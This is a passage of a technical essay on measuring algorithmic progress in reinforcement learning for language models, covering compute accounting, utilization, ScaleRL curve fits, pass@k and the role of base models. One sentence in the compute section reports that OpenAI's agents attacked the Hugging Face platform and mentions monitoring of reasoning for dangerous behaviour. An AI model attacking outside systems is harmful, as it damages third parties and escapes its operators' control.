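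Developers also generate rollouts that they never use. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a run in which the system started more rollouts than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones once enough others were complete, discarding 60% of all the rollouts it started. If the discarded rollouts are as long as the rest, the system generates 2.5 million tokens for every million used in training, which adds 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to the example.

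Many RL environments also use a language model as the grader, and a grader of the same size that reads the whole rollout adds 2 × 10¹⁷. Companies may also have a model monitor the reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. According to Lambert, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said that monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. At that rate, monitoring all the generated tokens here would add 1 × 10¹⁷.

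The total is now 14 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 75% more than the narrow count. The proportions are invented, but every item is a real use of compute, and developers could reasonably disagree about which to include. Running the environments also takes computation that a count of FLOP on AI chips leaves out, because ordinary processors open the files and run the software tests.

An estimate of how efficiently a finished recipe works should leave out failed runs and experiments, but an estimate of the compute used to find the recipe has to include them. They may use far more compute than the final run.

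Distillation makes it even harder to decide where one model's training ends. Suppose a developer spends 10 units of compute on each of six specialists, then 5 units on combining them in a single student. The whole process took 65 units, but the student's training took only 5. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, estimates usually count only the smaller model's training, so the missing compute shows up as a large gain in efficiency. A recipe that adds this stage could then appear to have improved thirteenfold only because the estimate left out the 60 units spent on the specialists.

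### Why GPU-hours don't translate neatly into FLOP

Companies are more likely to know how long their chips were busy than how many operations they performed. GPU-hours are the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they run. To convert them into FLOP, one also needs the chip's top speed and its utilization, the fraction of that speed it achieves on average:

FLOP = chips × seconds × top speed × utilization.

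A thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 hours at 40% utilization and 3.6 × 10²² at 10%. An analyst who assumes 40%, a reasonable figure for pretraining, overstates the compute of a run at 10% fourfold.

RL tends to have low utilization because rollouts vary widely in length. Suppose a system generates eight rollouts at once and waits for all of them before it updates the model. Seven take 10 minutes and one takes an hour. The system could do 480 minutes of generation in that hour but does only 130, or 27%.

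The differences are large in practice. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one message from the model, usually followed by a response from the environment.

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
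| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Lambert thinks the longest rollouts probably contain millions of tokens. The durations aren't enough to confirm this, because they include waiting time as well as the time spent generating tokens. A competitive programming rollout has a single turn, so most of its 34 minutes probably goes to generating tokens. A software engineering rollout averages about 22 seconds per turn, and part of that time is spent running commands and tests.

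Developers reduce the waiting by letting the model learn from finished rollouts while others are still running. Some rollouts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and learning suffers if those rollouts are too old. Chen and colleagues tested current systems by training open models with open-source software, using one group of chips to generate rollouts and another to train on them. Across four runs, the training chips spent between 30% and 74% of their time waiting. In the run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, the training chips achieved 10.5% of their top speed.

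The 74% came from a run whose tasks were too easy. On average, for 55% of the problems, every rollout succeeded, so the model could learn nothing from them. Most of the chips' output was useless for training, and the training chips had to wait for usable rollouts. The experiments used at most a few hundred chips, and leading companies may have more efficient systems. Still, the experiments show that the choice of tasks can change utilization a lot on the same hardware.

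Better engineering can also look like algorithmic progress. *StreamRL* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation with training and predicts which rollouts will be long to schedule them better. It does up to 2.66 times as much work per GPU-hour as earlier systems, but there is little or no gain per FLOP, because the model still generates and learns from about the same number of tokens. GPU-hours are the better unit for costs, but the pretraining estimates use FLOP, so a comparison with them has to use FLOP too.

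### How one improvement gives two rates

Suppose a company trains two models a year apart. Pretraining takes 95 units of compute both times, while RL compute rises 19x, from 5 units to 95. Total training compute therefore rises 1.9x, from 100 units to 190. Suppose also that achieving the newer model's improvement with the old methods would take a 38-fold increase in compute.

Dividing the improvement by the growth in total compute leaves 38/1.9, or 20x, to credit to better methods. Dividing it by the growth in RL compute leaves 38/19, or 2x. (The example uses 38x both times to keep the arithmetic simple. A real study would need two estimates, since multiplying RL alone by 38 may not help as much as multiplying all training by 38.)

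The 20x figure measures how much less training compute a given capability needs, which is what matters to a company planning its budget or a government setting a compute threshold. The 2x figure measures how much better RL itself has become. Most of the difference comes from moving compute into a stage that had received very little. That improved how the company used its budget, but it doesn't show that a unit of RL compute now achieves 20 times as much.

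The company can't easily repeat it, either. If RL grows another 19x the following year, from 95 units to 1,805, total compute rises from 190 units to 1,900, or 10x. The same 38-fold improvement would then come to 3.8x relative to total compute, but still 2x relative to RL compute. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier 20x would predict far too high a figure, even though RL methods were improving as fast as before.

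Uncertainty about RL compute affects the two figures very differently. The next table changes only the estimate of RL compute in the first year.

| RL compute in the first year | Gain measured on total compute | Gain measured on RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units | 19.5x | 1x |
| 5 units | 20x | 2x |
| 10 units | 21x | 4x |

If the estimate of the first year's RL compute is wrong, the gain measured on total compute hardly changes, because RL was a small part of that year's budget. The gain measured on RL compute changes by the same factor as the error, so an analyst who is wrong by a factor of two could report no progress, or 4x, when the true gain is 2x. Once RL is as large as pretraining, errors in the RL estimate also substantially change the gain measured on total compute. If RL in the second year took 190 units rather than 95, that gain would be about 13x rather than 20x.

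An analyst who misses a third of RL compute in both 2024 and 2026 will still get its growth right. But the items that are easiest to miss have probably become a larger share of the total. Model graders, specialist teachers, monitoring and hour-long rollouts all take more compute in 2026 than they did in 2024. If the analyst leaves them out, RL compute appears to grow more slowly than it did, and the analyst attributes gains from the missing compute to better methods.

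## Can anything in reinforcement learning do the work that loss does in pretraining?

Even with complete records of RL compute, researchers would still need a measure of capability, which loss provides in pretraining. The closest equivalent in RL is the share of new problems a model solves, which works fairly well as long as the starting model and the problem set stay the same. Developers change both with almost every release, so this measure can compare two recipes within one laboratory but can't track progress over several years.

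### What makes loss useful

The loss on each token of a test text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token coming next. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the loss on that token falls from 3.9 to 3.2, even if the model's most likely guess is still wrong. The average loss over a long text changes continuously and shows small improvements long before they turn wrong answers into right ones.

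Loss also falls smoothly as compute grows. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same percentage. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude, so researchers can train small models and predict the loss of much larger ones. They can also compare any two recipes by their loss on the same text, provided they correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. Loss saturates slowly, and it has kept falling as training runs have grown.

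Researchers can't simply keep measuring loss after RL, because RL rewards correct answers rather than good predictions of text. OpenAI has also said that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity.

### Rewards and pass rates

Developers can record training reward, the average score of the rollouts that the model learns from, without extra work. But they also choose its scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored programs by the fraction of ten tests they passed.

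The mix of training problems can also change during a run. Khatri and colleagues used a technique that permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. The average reward on the remaining problems can then fall while the model improves. Reward can also rise because the model has seen the same problems many times. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained on only 500 problems, and long runs with many rollouts per problem made the model worse on problems outside the training set.

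The pass rate on held-out problems avoids most of these difficulties. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each. The pass rate averages 16,000 attempts, so it can change in small steps, and every recipe is tested on the same problems. It is still less sensitive than loss. If the chance of solving a problem rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the pass rate over 16 attempts at that problem will almost always stay at zero. The pass rate can also saturate as models improve.

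A more sensitive alternative is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 0.1% chance of being solved at pass@1 and about a 64% chance at pass@1,024.

RL can raise pass@k at some values of k and lower it at others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem from the original and trained versions. BoxNet, in the last row, is a planning task.

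| Model and test | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@1,024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 15.7%, 33.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 12.0%, 24.0% | 76.7%, 83.3% |
| Gemma 3, BoxNet | 9.1%, 7.3% | 16.0%, 30.0% |

Whether RL made Qwen3 better or worse at AIME 2024 depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The fall at pass@1,024 is weak evidence, though, because it comes from two of the 30 problems. The original model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable for large k because repeated guessing eventually finds the right option. The original Qwen3 reached 100% on GPQA Diamond this way.

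### Measures borrowed from games

Researchers who train agents to play games have the same problem. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out that people design rewards ad hoc, so an agent's average score may jump or stall even while it learns steadily.

In 2023, Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed a way around this. They defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least training compute, in FLOP, that would produce an equally good agent. This puts different agents on one scale with a meaningful unit, which helps researchers decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more practice. But as Zheng and colleagues note, it can't predict how well a larger run will play, because its unit is compute rather than skill. It also depends on the methods available, so when someone finds a method that needs half the compute,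 all the values based on the old method have to change. Researchers also still need some other test to decide whether two agents are equally good.

Zheng and colleagues rated agents in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, using a version of Elo, the chess rating system. Every agent played the same 1,024 instances of a game. In each instance, the agent with the higher score in each pair counted as the winner, and the researchers converted the win rates into ratings. In Starpilot, the best rating rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, which corresponds to winning about 80% of the time against the agent with a tenth of the compute.

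Elo was much more predictable than the average game score. The researchers fitted their formula to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, their predictions of the win rate were off by about 6 percentage points in both games, and at 10¹⁹ the errors were about 11 points. The average score extrapolated worse in Starpilot, and in Craftax it didn't fit a simple curve even within the range of the data.

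This is the best evidence that RL can have a smooth measure of capability over a wide range of compute. However, the experiments used small networks that learned each game from scratch, not language models. A rating also has meaning only relative to the other agents in the comparison, so it doesn't measure how many programming tasks a model can complete.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, have made the most thorough attempt to build something like a pretraining scaling law for RL on language models. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for the RL of R1-Zero, though DeepSeek's chips were slower.

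They describe the course of an RL run with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

C is the RL compute used so far, measured in GPU-hours. R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply it rises around that point. A recipe can improve by raising A or by approaching the same A with less compute, which mostly shows up as a lower C_mid or a higher B.

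Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on examples of reasoning before RL. They measured the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps. They fitted the formula to each run after leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the curve.

The researchers first tried changes one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested each choice again by removing it from the full recipe and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they ran the recipe at larger scales, fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run and continuing to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off at about 0.65. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings up to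 0.015 from their central value, so the researchers treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

The recipes had different ceilings. In the early experiments, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces a mismatch between the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train on them, which run different software and so compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. A different training objective also raised the ceiling considerably. Many popular changes, such as different ways of averaging over tokens and of scaling the rewards within a batch, had little effect on the ceiling and mainly altered how fast the model approached it.

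One efficiency gain came from sending each update to the generating chips immediately, which reduced their idle time. Like StreamRL's scheduling, this saves GPU-hours but not necessarily FLOP.

Whether a change raises the ceiling or saves compute depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed individual choices from the finished recipe, all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. Even removing the precision fix, which had added 0.09 to the ceiling of the early recipe, made little difference, apparently because the other components had solved the same problem.

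The larger runs show why the ceiling is hard to judge early.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same model, longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same model, batch of 2,048 rather than 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

According to the fitted curves, the first run had made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers had made only about 12%. A researcher who stopped at that point would have chosen the recipe with the lower ceiling.

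### When two recipes have different ceilings

A compute-equivalent gain is a single number, but two RL curves often can't be compared with one. Suppose two recipes both start at R₀ = 0.2, with C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The old recipe has a ceiling of 0.6 and the new one a ceiling of 0.7. To find the compute that a recipe needs for a score R, we can rearrange the formula:

C = C_mid · ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B).

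To reach a score of 0.5, the old recipe needs 1,000 · (0.3/0.1), or 3,000 GPU-hours. The new one needs 1,000 · (0.3/0.2), or 1,500 GPU-hours, so the gain is 2x. The same calculation at other scores gives very different gains.

| Score | Old recipe (GPU-hours) | New recipe (GPU-hours) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 667 | 1.5x |
| 0.50 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2x |
| 0.58 | 19,000 | 3,167 | 6x |
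| 0.65 | never reaches it | 9,000 | undefined |

The two recipes don't change from row to row. The gain grows because the old recipe slows down as it approaches 0.6, where the compute it needs becomes infinite. A developer could truthfully report a gain of 1.5x or 6x for the same improvement. The last row has no gain to report because no amount of compute would get the old recipe there, although this row may be the most valuable result.

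If the two recipes had the same ceiling and the same B, C_mid alone would be enough to compare them. A new recipe with half the C_mid would need half the compute to reach any given score. But the ScaleRL experiments show that ceilings can differ between recipes.

Errors in the estimated ceiling also matter most at scores near it. Suppose the old recipe's true ceiling could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.62, given the 0.02 margin. At a score of 0.4, the gain stays between about 1.4x and 1.7x. At 0.58, it is 3x if the ceiling is 0.62 and undefined if the ceiling is 0.58. The gains are therefore least reliable at the scores that matter most for measuring frontier progress.

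Researchers could instead publish the whole curve, or compare the scores of both recipes at a few fixed budgets. In the example, the new recipe is ahead by 0.05 at 1,000 GPU-hours and by 0.09 at 9,000. These comparisons remain well defined even when the new recipe scores above the old one's ceiling. But researchers can't multiply score differences to get effective compute, the quantity used in forecasts based on the pretraining estimates.

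### How far ahead the curves can predict

The ceiling may also come partly from the choice of formula. Several groups in 2026 described RL with a log-linear law, in which the score rises by the same number of points each time compute doubles. Meta reported this pattern in the training scores of its model Muse Spark, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues. A log-linear curve has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a score that can't exceed 100%, but it might hold over even the longest training runs so far.

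Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the log-linear and sigmoid laws. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on mathematics and another on mathematics and some coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as in the fitted range. Within that range, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely, while the mixed run was closer to the levelling off that the sigmoid law predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average across tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

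The ceilings that Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted depended on how they set up the fit. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fitting the sigmoid to the same scores from the mixed run gave a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. For the mathematics run on MATH500, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. They warn that these values don't establish where performance would end up in a much longer run.

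Khatri and colleagues have a good reply for their own data. They fitted a power law, the usual choice in pretraining, to the same 100,000-hour run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from one stretch of the data and 0.74 from another, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. That makes the sigmoid the better tool for a run long enough to show the curve bending. Most runs are not that long. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could fit ceilings only for models with 20 million parameters, because larger models would have needed about ten times more RL compute per run. (The ceilings it did find varied with pretraining loss, so they depend on the base model as well as the recipe.)

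Even if scores had no ceiling, the compute gain from a new recipe can still depend on the target score. Suppose an old recipe adds 4 points with each doubling of compute and a new one adds 5, starting from the same score at the same compute. To gain 20 points, the old recipe needs five doublings and the new one needs four, so the compute gain is 2x. To gain 40 points, they need ten and eight, so it is 4x.

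In both studies, researchers checked their language-model predictions at about two to three times the compute used to fit them. That range is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but a yearly rate of progress has to cover much larger changes in compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Estimating how o1's recipe would have performed with o3's budget would therefore require extrapolating far beyond the range these studies tested.

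### The best settings change with the budget

Comparing recipes fairly requires good settings for each one at every compute budget. In pretraining, researchers have rules for adjusting model size and the amount of data as compute grows. Cheng, Xie and colleagues looked for similar rules in RL, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and three open models.

The total number of rollouts in a run is the number of problems in each batch times the rollouts per problem times the number of updates. A run with 32 problems per batch, 8 rollouts per problem and 1,000 updates generates 256,000 rollouts. A run with 32 problems per batch, 64 rollouts per problem and 125 updates generates the same number, but the two may give different results.

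With little compute, few rollouts per problem worked best because they left compute for more updates to the model. As compute grew, runs with few rollouts levelled off, and runs with more rollouts overtook them. The best number of rollouts rose with compute up to a limit. On fairly easy problems the limit was 512, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it was 256. On hard problems it was lower still, because the model rarely succeeded and extra rollouts often taught it nothing.

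The answer also depended on what the researchers wanted to improve. More rollouts mainly helped the model get all four answers right on easy problems and at least one right on hard problems. A recipe tuned for consistency could therefore look inefficient on a test of whether the model can solve a problem at all, and vice versa.

Suppose a developer compares a new recipe with one from 2024 that uses 8 rollouts per problem, running the old recipe with a 2026 budget. If the developer doesn't retune the old recipe, it will do worse than it could, and the new one will look like a bigger improvement than it is. Khatri and colleagues found little difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem with the batch size held constant, so modest changes in the number of rollouts may not matter much. The IsoCompute experiments found larger differences across a far wider range.

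Some training choices can help on one set of problems and hurt on another. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point and for losing variety in its answers gave the best results on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. Testing on either set alone would have given a misleading picture of how well the technique works.

Zheng and colleagues also found the best model size for each compute budget in their games. With ten times as much compute, the best model was about 2.7 times as large and trained on about 3.7 times as many game frames. Their formulas overestimated the best size for a larger run by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax, with little loss of performance in either game. A comparable study of language models would take much more compute, because pretraining fixes a model's size before RL starts and researchers would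 first have to pretrain a series of models of different sizes.

The Craftax experiments also showed that a smooth overall trend can hide reversals. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think the agents were losing their skill at fighting enemies as they learned to enter a dungeon, which was more rewarding. The smaller model could reuse its capacity for the new skill, and it saw more of the game for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not exist for every RL environment.

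### Why curves from different problem sets don't join

Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. The checker and the limit on answer length also have to stay the same, and so do the chips and software if compute is measured in GPU-hours. Pretraining researchers can change the model and its training data and still measure loss on the same text. In the RL studies, the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so changing the collection also changes the test.

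A pass rate depends on how hard the problems are, so 0.6 on one collection of problems doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 on another. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and coding together, the fitted ceilings on the pass rate were 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for coding. The higher ceiling for coding doesn't mean that the model was better at coding, since the coding problems may have been easier.

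Developers make the comparison even harder by choosing problems to suit the model. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2025 on problems of suitable difficulty, and its score rises from 0.3 to 0.6. In 2026, the developer trains a much stronger model on harder problems, and its score also rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The two curves could look identical, and nobody could tell from them how much better the second model is. It would also be arbitrary to place the second curve after the first, as if it continued from 0.6.

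Testing both finished models on both sets would show which model is stronger, but not how well the old recipe could have done with the new problems, which might raise the performance ceiling by themselves. To find that out, the developer would have to train the newer starting model on the new problems with the old recipe.

Improvement on one kind of problem also does not reliably predict improvement on others. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, RL on mathematics lowered Qwen3's score on a test of software tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%, but training on the same problems raised Gemma 3's score from 43.3% to 52.6%. A curve fitted only to mathematics scores would have shown progress for both models but not this difference.

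Developers could test every new recipe on the same held-out problems for years. That would give them a common scale, but like any benchmark, the problem set would be open to saturation and contamination.

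## How much of the gain comes from a better base model?

The same RL recipe can look much more effective because developers apply it to a better base model. They usually improve both between releases, and outsiders see only the finished model. In experiments with small models, the quality of the base model predicts the result after RL very well. But better base models probably can't explain every gain. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that its base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the finished models improved enormously.

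### Splitting a gain between two causes

Suppose a developer has an old and a new base model, and an old and a new recipe, and tests all four combinations.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20% | 50% |
| New base model | 30% | 80% |

Suppose a developer changes both the base model and the post-training recipe, and the finished model's score rises from 20% to 80%. If the developer changes the recipe first, the recipe adds 30 points and the base model then adds another 30. If the developer changes the base model first, it adds 10 points and the recipe then adds 50. Both calculations are right, because the new recipe adds 20 more points on the new base model than on the old one, and there is no correct way to divide those 20 points between the two changes. Outsiders usually see only the 20% and the 80%, so they can't even work out that the recipe contributed between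 30 and 50 points.

How well real recipes work also depends heavily on the starting model. ScaleRL had a higher performance ceiling on a larger model, and RL on the same mathematics problems made Qwen3 worse at using software tools but made Gemma 3 better.

Companies that keep their models private rarely disclose which base model they used. When Ho and Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training, they had to guess which base models OpenAI and Anthropic had used for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic improved the base model between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training accounts for only part of the roughly 10x gain that Ho and Berg estimated.

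### Rewards that contain no information

Researchers can check how much of a gain depends on the reward by replacing the reward with noise. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

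Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning by writing code. The model can't run the code, but its answers tend to be more accurate when it writes some. The RL algorithm they used can reinforce what a model already does often, even when the rewards are random. During training, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to more than 90%.

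Wu and colleagues blame contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. More than half the time, it reproduced the rest word for word, but it almost never did so on a test released after the model. They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. On those, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

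Under both explanations, the gain comes from pretraining. A researcher who tested a worthless RL method on this model and this benchmark could have reported an improvement of about 20 points. A comparison with random rewards would have revealed the problem, because only about 8 of the 29 points depended on rewarding the right answers.

More recent experiments with a different Qwen model are more encouraging for RL. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained Qwen3-4B on automatically generated logic problems. Each problem gives the model some facts and rules, along with four candidate statements, only one of which follows from those facts and rules. The properties in the facts have made-up names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The simplest version uses only "if-then" rules, while the richest also uses "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

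The researchers then tested the model on eight ordinary benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. Its average score rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the richest version, but levelled off at around 52% with the simplest. Neither fine-tuning on examples nor RL with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced these gains.

Some of the eight benchmarks, including MATH-500, may have been in Qwen3's training data, which could have inflated the scores. But memorization doesn't explain well why some versions of the training problems helped more than others. After about 100 steps each, training on the simplest logic had added 2.3 points and training on the richest had added 6.3. If RL only helped the model recall answers it had already seen, the type of logic in the problems should matter much less.

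### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

Even with correct rewards, RL might only make a model more reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues argued this in 2025. They found that a base model matches or beats its RL-trained version on pass@k when k, the number of attempts, is large.

A small example shows how RL could have this effect. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 1% of attempts and another in 0.1%. After RL, it solves the first in 50% of attempts and never solves the second. The average pass@1 rises from 0.55% to 25%, but pass@1,024 falls from about 82% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one good answer, although it solves fewer of the problems when given many attempts.

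Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite, that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) saw both patterns, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a July 2026 paper, tests these views with chess, where one can calculate the probability that a model gives to every legal move. The researchers pretrained small language models on records of human games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about positions. Then they ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

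On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already rated as likely. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. This helps explain why pass@1 rose throughout training while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models, and sometimes fell slightly.

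These results support the view of Sun and colleagues that RL does both, but they don't show that RL creates abilities from nothing. A move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so the model could already produce it. The logic experiments are more suggestive, because models trained on longer proofs could solve problems that needed even longer ones, although they did no better than guessing at around three times the length they had trained on. Testing whether the original model could already solve some of these problems would take a very large number of attempts.

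Extrapolating the rate of progress requires knowing how RL improves a model. If RL mainly makes rare successes common, its gains will shrink as fewer rare successes remain, and developers will need a better base model to keep improving. If RL can combine old skills into new ones, better post-training recipes could keep improving the same base model for longer.

### How well pretraining loss predicts the result

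The chess study also provides the clearest measurement of how the base model affects RL. The researchers saved models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, at different points in pretraining. They gave all of them the same fine-tuning and the same kind of RL, which produced 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Over the range they tested, the score after RL roughly followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C/C_ref).

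R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, and C is the RL compute. The reference amount C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP, so f(L) is the score at that level of RL compute. g(N, T) is the number of points gained each time RL compute rises tenfold, and it depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and final score had a strength of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 means that ordering the models from lowest to highest loss also orders them from highest to lowest score. Loss predicted scores after long RL better than it predicted scores before RL. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, while the number of parameters mattered less.

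Under this formula, a better base model could be mistaken for a better recipe. Suppose an old base model scores 40% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A new base model scores 45% after the same amount of RL with the same recipe. The old model would need 10²¹ FLOP to match it, so an analyst who ignored the change of base model would report a 10x gain in RL efficiency.

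The error can grow with the budget if the new base model was also trained on more text. Suppose the new model gains 6 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute, rather than 5. With 10²¹ FLOP of RL, it scores 51%. The old model would need about 16 times as much RL compute to reach that score, so the analyst would report a 16x gain, although the recipe still hasn't changed.

The researchers also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. Starting RL early from a weak base model usually wasted compute. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. For pass@16, extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL. The value of better pretraining relative to more RL therefore depends on the budget and the measure of success.

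The researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics. They pretrained an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and saved 14 versions, trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. After RL on about 25,000 problems, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and versions trained on more tokens improved faster. But all 14 came from a single training run, so loss fell as the number of tokens rose, and the experiment can't separate their effects. All the models in the study are tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers treat the formula as a local trend that fails once the best models approach saturation on a test.

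### OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5

For leading models, the best available evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published a chart of the log-perplexity of its base models on a private collection of code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model behind the company's recent results in mathematics scored about 0.76. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (This "typical" chance is the geometric mean, e raised to minus the log-perplexity.)

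According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 153.8. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

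If he is right, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to the experiment that outsiders need, because it changed the post-training recipe while keeping the quality of the base model roughly constant. But the base model's quality may have changed more than the chart suggests.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is the most serious complication. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared one tokenizer, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o. The vocabulary grew from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000, according to Metehan's *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer*. A larger vocabulary contains longer chunks of text, so the same file usually has fewer tokens, each harder to predict. The average loss per token can then rise even if the model predicts the whole file equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this.

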